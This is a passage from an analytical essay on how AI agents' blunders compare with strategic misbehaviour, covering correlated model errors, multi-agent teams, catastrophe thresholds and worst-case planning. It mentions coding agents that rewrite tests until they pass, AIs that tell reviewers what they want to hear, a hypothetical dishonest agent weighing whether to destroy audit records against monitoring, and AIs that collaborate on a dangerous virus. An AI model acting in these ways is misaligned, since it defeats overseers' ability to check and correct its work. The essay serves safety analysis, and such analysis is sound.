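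Newer models show the pattern at least as strongly. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

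n / [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

By this formula, the three leading models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges, made from five older and weaker models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. The effective number doesn't measure accuracy, and the leading models were still far more accurate than the older group. But a majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one model alone.

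Part of this correlation may come from errors in the tests. If a test contains wrong answer labels, two perfect models will both appear wrong on exactly those questions. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors, which alone could make better models look more alike. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation among the ten weaker judges hardly changed. This may not hold for the leading models, because the weaker judges erred on more than a third of the pairs, while a few bad labels could make up a large share of the leading models' errors.

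Estimates of excess agreement also depend on the baseline, which is how much agreement the analyst expects from models that are not too alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the excess can virtually disappear when the baseline changes. For instance, an analyst who expects every model to struggle with hard questions will find less agreement left to explain. This is a fair objection to claims about why models agree, but it matters less to somebody who runs 1,000 agents, because the agents all fail together whether the cause is a shared blind spot or a case that is hard for everyone.

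### Pairs of models can hide the worst case

Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often the whole group fails at once. Suppose errors come in four equally common kinds and each of three checkers misses two of them. In one group, the first checker misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4. A second group is the same except that its third checker misses 2 and 3. In either group, any two checkers both miss a quarter of the errors, as they would if their misses were independent. But all three checkers in the first group miss every error of kind 1, while every error is caught by at least one checker in the second group.

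Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for mistakes shared by 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 gave a wrong answer to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, which is about 2.5 times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, must fail on those problems. The count is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 problems may have mistakes in the answer key.

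In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They took 48 programs that had passed an initial test and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

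Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed 387 times, but the average majority vote among three programs failed only 131 times, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five, the vote achieved only 24%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. Voting may therefore help least in unusual situations, which are also where an agent's false beliefs are most likely to go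 unnoticed.

### When everyone adopts the best model

Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin the whole harvest in a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

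In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The result requires two conditions. To state the first, let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the candidates that π puts first and second:

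E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

One condition is that a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice, even when another ranking disagrees about who is best. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm then more often leaves a good candidate available.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what its rival did, even though the two would hire better people overall if both used humans. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second gets the list's second choice, along with any mistakes in the list. With a separate ranking, it has another chance to find a good candidate whom the first ranking placed too low. The theorem does not cover every algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would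 leave both firms better off.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) expresses doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out of every job, but treats the loss of independent information as a more serious concern. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants by lottery. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, which a lottery would not take into account.

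The theorem also depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two companies that run coding agents on their own separate databases don't compete in this way, so both are usually better off with the more accurate model. For them, the danger of monoculture is that, on rare occasions, both agents will fail at the same time.

Copies of one model may do poorly when agents in a group need to act differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that whatever makes language models good at coordinating also makes them fragile when varied actions are valuable. A small change to the agents' prompts can sometimes create that variety. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could finish all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents requested one resource and at least two requested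 another. When each agent in a group saw a different number in its prompt, total demand for the first resource hardly changed, but 9 of the 24 groups made a mix of requests that let them finish every job.

### Agents that leave the problem to each other

A team can also fail without its members sharing an error, if each agent does its own part well but nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

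With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on one task.

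The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents led by 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and it explained much less of the gap on the news task. The labels could also be biased, because the Claude model that assigned them knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

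A team that never tests its finished program blunders in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't detect that the program misses patients. An agent that sees the missed patients and decides they are somebody else's job is closer to reckless. The same remedy helped with both. The researchers had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents in nearly every case. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably do so, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and a group chat helped only in some cases. All the agents ran on Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

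Agents that work for different people face a further difficulty because they have no common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams of agents that each served one user. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose agents could message each other, and 7% as a team whose agents could not.

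Larger teams were often less active. As the number of Claude Sonnet 5 agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The average team of 16 therefore had fewer active agents (1.6) than the average team of 4 (2.6), although the two sizes faced different scenarios. Somebody in a large enough group would probably notice a problem if each agent were equally likely to act whatever the size of the group, but these results undermine that assumption.

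Other failures came from bad timing. When agents arranged a group meal or trip, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it reached that agent's context before the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed cases with a software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the rule. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, although a lead agent had helped a great deal with the computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse, but each kind of failure seems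 to need its own remedy.

### Can developers fix a shared flaw everywhere at once?

Shared models also have an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them. Suppose 1,000 customers each use a copy with the same flaw, which makes a copy lose data about once in 1,000 days. The first customer loses data after about a day. If the developer releases a correction three days later, about three more customers will have lost data, and the other 996 are safe. If the 1,000 copies had 1,000 different flaws, the developer might learn of each one only after it had done damage, and nearly every customer would eventually lose data. A single widely used model also gives developers more experience to learn from and lets them concentrate their testing.

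This works only if the failures are spread out over time and somebody notices the first one. If a change of date, a cloud outage or a new version of a tool triggers the flaw in every copy within the same hour, all 1,000 customers lose their data before anyone can respond. The same happens if the damage stays hidden, for example because the agents have been corrupting backups that nobody has tried to restore. A correction also doesn't bring back data that customers have already lost.

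Correcting the flaw changes every copy and can introduce a new flaw. A developer with 1,000 agents can limit this risk by sending the update to 10 of them first and watching them for a week. A bad update would then break only those 10, but the other 990 would keep the old flaw for another week.

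## Could blunders cause a catastrophe?

People have lost data, money and weeks of work because of the blunders described so far. Researchers disagree about whether blunders could cause far greater harm, partly because they use words like "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm.

A blunder could be a catastrophe by one definition and fall far short of another. After a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission spoke of "catastrophic consequences", although the error injured nobody (SEC, 2013). *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theories, applies the word to systems that could kill hundreds of people with one blow or contaminate large areas of land. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a much higher bar with "severe harm", meaning incidents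 that significantly harm humanity. The computer scientist Alan Bundy also distinguishes threats to humanity from threats to individual people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth worries about an AI that kills everyone or permanently takes away their power.

### The case that ordinary safety engineering is enough

Shah and colleagues base their optimism mainly on a comparison with people. A mistake has no adversary behind it, so standard practices such as testing can greatly reduce the risk. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect them to work about as well for AI. They admit that the human record looks good partly because the threshold for severe harm is so high.

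They make two exceptions. The first is AI that does original research, which might develop a harmful technology without realizing the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already warned about it, but without that warning an AI might have developed it. Asking the AI about side effects would not help, because it would not know about them either. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition could push governments to deploy AI despite the risks.

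The human record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if no mistake has significantly harmed humanity in the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, that record alone can't rule out a risk of 3.7% per year, which most people would find alarming. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 80 years without such a mistake.

Agents also differ from people in ways that affect how well safety engineering works. They act faster, so colleagues have less time to notice an error. They act more often, so an agent that is ten times as reliable as a person but makes a thousand times as many decisions will make a hundred times as many errors. An agent may have far more authority than a junior employee, as the one at PocketOS did once it found a key to the company's whole account. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand employees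 are much less likely to do.

Some differences favour AI. Engineers can put an agent through thousands of simulated emergencies before it starts work, which they can't do with a person. They can also limit its speed and authority. DeepMind's argument is therefore reasonable if engineers take these precautions. Shah and colleagues state the same condition, expecting precautions to contain the risk "as long as we continue to apply these" to AI.

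### What speed did at Knight Capital

Knight's loss involved ordinary trading software, not AI, but it is a good example of how much damage a small mistake can do at machine speed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the full sequence of events.

Knight used a program called a router to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out a large order in smaller pieces, and a counter stopped it once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm replaced Power Peg with new code, which reused the flag that had switched on the old function. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

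On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched Power Peg back on. It kept sending orders because it had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but employees did not usually read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

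The case supports both sides. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. But it found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented this one, which fits DeepMind's argument. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

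The damage was also limited because other traders were on the opposite side of Knight's trades and gained much of what it lost. An error that releases a toxic gas would cause harm without a matching gain for anyone else.

### Accidents that no single precaution prevents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, however hard people try to prevent them. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part rapidly affects others and leaves little time or slack for a correction. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are a built-in property of the system, even if they are rare.

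A system is vulnerable in this way only if it is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. A university is complex, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island, according to *Accidents, Normal*, four failures occurred together, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made things worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

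Agents can push a system towards both properties, because their behaviour is hard to predict and they can act on other software immediately. Railway's API is an example of tight coupling, because it left PocketOS no time to undo its agent's request.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident because it makes the system more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

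But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as backup parts and extra safety devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the airspace into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct their mistakes. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. A ship should carry lifeboats whatever might sink it. Similarly, a company can protect live data by keeping its agents away from it, without predicting what will cause their errors.

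This is a strong reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it gives less reassurance that companies will choose the safer design. Dulac and colleagues note that tightly coupled systems are often more efficient, so somebody has to decide how much efficiency to give up. NASA's space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or would leave it dependent on a backup. At any given time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in place that let the shuttle fly with possible problems unresolved.

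Many of the worst disasters were not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. *Accidents, Normal* classifies the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the shuttle Challenger and the gas leak at Bhopal in India as avoidable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. It blames such failures partly on pressure to produce more and on investigations that find it convenient to blame operators. These disasters count against Perrow's pessimism, but they are also a problem for DeepMind's argument, because people knew how to prevent them and did not.

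Knight's loss is hard to classify. It required several oversights over nine years, each harmless by itself, as is typical of a normal accident. But one ordinary precaution would have prevented it.

### Why most accidents stop short of catastrophe

The leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of a similar disaster for decades, yet it happened only once. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have caused a similar disaster, but none of them met the other conditions for a catastrophe.

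The Bhopal disaster required a large amount of toxic gas, wind in the wrong direction, people living nearby without warning, and a poor emergency response. If four such conditions were independent and each were present in 20% of accidents, for illustration, all four would coincide in one accident out of 625. An attacker could wait for the right wind, but a blundering agent would need all the conditions to coincide by chance. This is a good reason to expect most blunders to do limited damage.

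This protection weakens as accidents become more frequent. After 625 accidents of this kind, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one had become a catastrophe. The protection is also weaker if an agent's error itself creates the conditions for a catastrophe, for example by disabling the alarm that would have warned people to leave.

### Machines trusted too far

Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argues that the real danger comes from machines that are too dumb. People see a program beat a champion at the board game Go and assume it is clever in other ways. They then rely on such systems for tasks the systems can't handle. A medical program, for instance, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it cannot diagnose. Bundy thinks errors like these threaten individuals but not humanity, unless people let a machine use weapons of mass destruction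 on its own.

He believes the United States came close to doing so. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would destroy them within seconds. No human could have checked the alarm in that time. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the system would most likely respond to a false alarm and start the war it was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but humans were there to stop any retaliation.

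The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983. Its satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

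Petrov knew roughly what an attack should look like, and he had a few minutes to think. A modern AI model could easily have the same knowledge, but if a government connected the model directly to its weapons to save time, nobody could correct it when it was wrong. It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to war, because Petrov did not control any missiles and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

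Human checks also fail, especially in military operations. *Accidents, Normal* describes how two US fighter jets shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had already flown past to inspect them. Dulac and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a sign that combat makes even highly trained crews less reliable. That mistake killed 290 people, which makes it a catastrophe by Perrow's standard, but it would have met DeepMind's standard only if it had led to a much larger war.

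These cases support DeepMind's exception for military use. They also suggest that requiring a person to approve an action is a useful safeguard only if that person has enough time and independent information. An officer who sees only the AI's conclusion may repeat its mistake.

Bundy's view of AI is out of date. He expected systems to remain brilliant in one narrow area and useless elsewhere, and a reader's letter in *Communications of the ACM* objected at the time that his four examples did not give the full picture. Today's agents can complete a week's work in a range of technical jobs. This range probably makes misplaced trust more likely, because few users could say which of a hundred similar tasks an agent will get wrong, whereas everybody knows that a chess program can't drive a car.

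### Safety research that only looks sound

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth describes a likely route to disaster. A company builds an AI about as capable as its own researchers and asks it how to ensure the safety of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The AI produces a solution that looks right but has a serious flaw. The researchers have no experience with superintelligence and cannot test the solution on one without first building it, so they accept the solution. The company then builds the superintelligence and finds out too late that the solution does not work.

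In this story, disaster can happen even if nobody wants it and the AI deceives no one. Wentworth thinks this path to catastrophe is more typical than deliberate scheming by the early AI. He doubts that asking the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal would help, because finding an argument that convinces the researchers is easier than solving the problem. He has similar doubts about showing that the AI is not scheming, since an honest AI can still be wrong.

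In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one reader asked why an AI that solves long-standing puzzles in physics or biology would do bad safety research. Wentworth replied that the difference is how easily people can check the work. When they can't check it well, their judgements have predictable biases, and training rewards a model for appealing to those biases. He pointed out that AI had achieved its most impressive results in areas such as mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest.

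The argument is right that researchers often discover a result is wrong when something built on it fails, and here that failure would be the catastrophe. If a safety plan depends on 20 independent results, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about a third. Adding AI reviewers may not help much, because leading models make so many of the same mistakes that three reviewers can catch few more errors than one.

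The main dispute is whether researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them, which would let developers test their methods on each new generation and discover wrong assumptions. Wentworth expects most current safety methods to fail after even fairly minor changes in how AI works. If Shah and colleagues are right, a flawed solution would probably cause visible trouble before anybody relied on it for a superintelligence. Another reader suggested that intermediate systems could also produce convincing evidence of the danger, which might persuade companies to slow down.

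Wentworth's conclusion also depends on his belief that a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous by default. Someone who rejects that premise could still accept that AI will produce flawed research, but would expect the flaws to do much less harm.

Flawed research is a blunder if the AI made an honest error. If the AI has learned to tell reviewers what they want to hear, its behavior is closer to that of coding agents that rewrite tests until they pass. The company may not be able to tell which has happened, and the result could be equally bad.

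### When the people blunder and the AI does not

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes disasters that resemble these but have a different cause. In the main scenario, the AIs are only slightly more capable than people in the relevant fields, and their goals are recognizably bad. They work with human sympathizers to develop a dangerous virus, partly in public. The people who could stop them are busy, have been talked out of their concern, or are helping. In other examples, a government orders a company to switch off its safety filters, or developers skip a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

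The AIs in the main scenario cause harm strategically, and humans make most of the blunders. How often agents delete the wrong files is therefore almost irrelevant to how likely these scenarios are. The essay relies instead on examples of carelessness around AI. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the sign of a training reward, so a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had ended.

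Human carelessness also makes agents' blunders more dangerous, because the same people have to notice warnings and maintain safeguards. However, one reader argued that AIs that can't rapidly improve themselves are much less likely to kill everyone. Such AIs might instead cause a disaster that destroys the chip factories and laboratories needed for further AI development but leaves many people alive. DeepMind would surely call that severe harm, but it is not the outcome Wentworth fears.

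### Can people correct the mistake in time?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes situations helps compare these routes. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can cause irreversible harm.

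Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the AI makes good decisions afterwards. Let k be the delay before people can correct the AI, measured in decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the AI's total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of:

ρk√T

The average loss per decision then falls as the AI makes more decisions, and is a tenth as large after 100 times as many. This is only a goal, because the standard proof requires simplifying assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy. Reaching it also helps only if ρk, the total damage the AI can do before people retrain it, is small compared with everything at stake.

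That product can be large because either k or ρ is large. Knight lost only about $115 per trade on average, but k was large because its router made 4 million trades before anybody stopped it. For a decision to launch nuclear weapons, ρ is so large that even a delay of one decision is too long.

Each route from a blunder to a catastrophe requires its own conditions:

| Route | Conditions it needs | What could stop it |
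|---|---|---|
| One irrecoverable decision, such as a missile launch | The agent has the authority to act, and nobody can check its decision in time | A human decision, with enough time and independent information |
| Small errors that repeat or spread quickly | Tight coupling, and no automatic limit on the total damage | A limit that halts the system without waiting for a person |
| The same error in many copies | One event triggers the flaw everywhere before developers can correct it | Gradual release, and different systems for critical services |
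| A dangerous discovery | Neither the AI nor its users recognize the hazard, and somebody builds or releases the result | Outside review and containment before anyone makes it |
| Flawed safety research | Reviewers miss the error, and the developer relies on it for a system that people cannot correct | Tests on weaker systems, and a delay while doubts remain |

Most of what agents do today meets none of these sets of conditions. A deleted database can ruin a small company, but for society it is a low-stakes event. Other companies can learn from it, and developers can retrain the model. DeepMind's conclusion is therefore convincing for ordinary office and programming work, even if agents keep blundering.

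Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. This is practical for missile launches because everybody knows the stakes in advance, and they note that the leaders of the United States and China have both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The recommendation is less convincing for research, because it cannot cover high-stakes decisions that people mistake for routine ones. A laboratory may not know which of its thousands of experiments is dangerous, and a company that accepts a flawed safety result will not think it is taking an unusual risk.

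Christiano adds that disaster is possible even if every decision is low-stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. An AI could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand what the steps were leading to. They would have time to retrain it but would not know which decisions to correct.

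## Does preparing for an ideal adversary also protect against blunders?

Much AI safety work prepares for a highly capable AI that pursues a harmful goal and exploits any gap in its safeguards. If those safeguards also limit the harm from confused agents, developers have little need for a separate defence against blunders. Otherwise, a company could be well protected against a scheming AI and still lose its data because an agent made a mistake.

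The argument that they do is short. Suppose engineers have shown that an agent can't cause more than $10,000 of harm whatever it does, because it can spend only $10,000 and can't touch anything else of value. A blunder is one of the things the agent could do, so a blunder can't cost more than $10,000 either. In symbols, let A be the set of all behaviours open to the agent, and let H(a) be the harm that behaviour a causes. Suppose that:

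max H(a) over every a in A ≤ L

Then H(b) ≤ L for any behaviour b in A, whatever led the agent to it. The limit also holds for the average harm from an agent that acts at random, since an average can't exceed the largest value.

L is a *worst-case bound*, a limit on harm that holds for every behaviour in a stated set, including the most harmful one. The inclusion argument is valid, but it applies only if the people preparing for an adversary find a limit for the whole set, and they often find one for only part of it.

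### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The hope that preparing for an adversary also protects against blunders comes from computer security. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to prove who they are. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet experts took 12 years to notice a disastrous flaw in one and 17 years to notice a flaw in another. Protocols are hard to get right because an opponent can alter the messages. Anderson and Needham compare designing one to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong" at the worst possible moment. They call this Satan's computer, and hope that its lessons will help with the more common problem of Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

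Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable programs, which have to work despite random errors, from secure programs, which have to work despite an intelligent opponent who keeps trying to make them fail in the worst way at the worst time. Security engineering has long aimed at both, and Anderson's *Curriculum Vitae* describes it as building systems that stay dependable in the face of "malice, error or mischance".

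Some lessons from defending against adversaries also apply to blunders. Anderson and Needham recommend that messages state explicitly whom and what they concern. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the cash card without tying it to the account number, so a criminal could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. The same rule would help a confused agent. The agent at PocketOS identified the volume it deleted only by a code. If Railway had required every deletion request to name the environment as well, its system could have refused a request to delete a "staging" volume that was really in production.

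In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why adversaries are harder to withstand than accidents. He imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs per second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one. Yudkowsky concludes that optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for unusual outcomes, matters more than the adversary. A system that survives such a search should easily survive bad luck. His example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. In trying to make it secure, they also made it extremely robust.

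However, an agent's blunders are very different from random inputs. A stream of random characters would never have produced a valid deletion request with a working key. A language model writes well-formed commands and directs them at real targets, so it can reach a dangerous state far more often than random noise, even without aiming for one. A blundering agent therefore falls somewhere between Murphy and Satan, and safeguards against random faults may be too weak for it.

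Yudkowsky also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from the deeper skill of relying on fewer assumptions. For example, an ordinary paranoid might hide the file that contains everybody's passwords. A better designer stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't turn back into the password. Hiding the file doesn't help if an agent with access to it emails it to the wrong person. Hashing limits the harm in that case too, because the protection doesn't depend on how the file got out.

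Designers don't always reach this deeper level. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed failures in retail banking and found that the designers of cryptographic systems had used the wrong threat model. Most frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures rather than technical attacks. This shows that people who prepare for a brilliant opponent can overlook simple weaknesses. The fraudsters were still adversaries, though, so the survey doesn't show how well the banks withstood accidents.

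### Copy or wipe

Suppose an agent has full access to a company's customer data. A thief who controlled the agent would gain 10 by copying the data, and the theft would cost the company 100. The thief would gain nothing by wiping the data, but wiping it would cost the company 1,000.

| Behaviour | Gain to the adversary | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the data | 10 | 100 |
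| Wipe the data | 0 | 1,000 |

An ideal adversary with the thief's goal would copy the data, so a planner who considers only this adversary prepares for a loss of 100. If an agent then mistakes the data for a test copy and wipes it, the company loses 1,000, ten times what the planner prepared for.

The planner made no mistake about the adversary. The error was to use the harm from one behaviour as a limit for all of them. If a* is the behaviour that gains the adversary most, then:

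H(a*) ≤ max H(a) over every a in A

The two sides are equal only if the adversary's best option is also the company's worst outcome. That is true of an adversary who wants to do as much damage as possible, such as Schneier's intelligent opponent. But the ideal optimizer in arguments about AI risk usually has some other goal, and harms people because they are in its way or have something it needs. Preparing for this optimizer limits the harms that are useful to it.

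A plan like this can also misdirect spending. If the company spends its whole security budget on preventing copying, the thief has nothing left to gain, and the planner may report that the risk is close to zero even though a wipe could still cause a loss of 1,000. A wipe does ten times as much damage as a theft, so wipes would do as much damage on average as thefts even if they happened only a tenth as often.

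An adversary might have a reason to wipe the data, such as demanding a ransom or hiding an earlier crime. If wiping were worth 15 to the adversary, an ideal optimizer would wipe the data, and the planner would prepare for a loss of 1,000. This small change in the adversary's assumed goal would raise the planned loss tenfold, which is a good reason not to base a limit on one goal. Considering every possible goal, including wiping data for its own sake, would give the correct maximum, but it would be simpler to ask which action would do the most harm.

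Companies face the same choice when they hire a red team to attack a system and find its weaknesses. A team that tries to steal data unnoticed will mostly find ways to do that. To learn how much damage a blunder could do, the company would need to ask the team to cause as much damage as possible in a test environment, regardless of who would benefit or whether anyone would notice.

### Actions that a clever adversary would avoid

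A planner may also ignore an action because a clever adversary would be afraid of getting caught. Suppose an agent could destroy a company's audit records. This would be worth 50 to a dishonest agent if nobody noticed, but would cost it 1,000 if somebody did, because the company would shut it down. If the company detects 90% of such acts, the agent's expected gain is:

0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −895

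Monitoring wouldn't protect the records from a confused agent, because a penalty can't deter it and the system would report the loss just after the records were gone. A planner who prepares only for an ideal optimizer might still decide that monitoring is enough, since that optimizer would leave the records alone to avoid the penalty.

Monitoring can still limit the harm from a blunder if it raises the alarm before the damage is complete, or if the company can restore what it lost. It reduces strategic harm in the same ways, and also by deterring it. An estimate of the harm from blunders should therefore count the benefit of faster repairs but not of deterrence.

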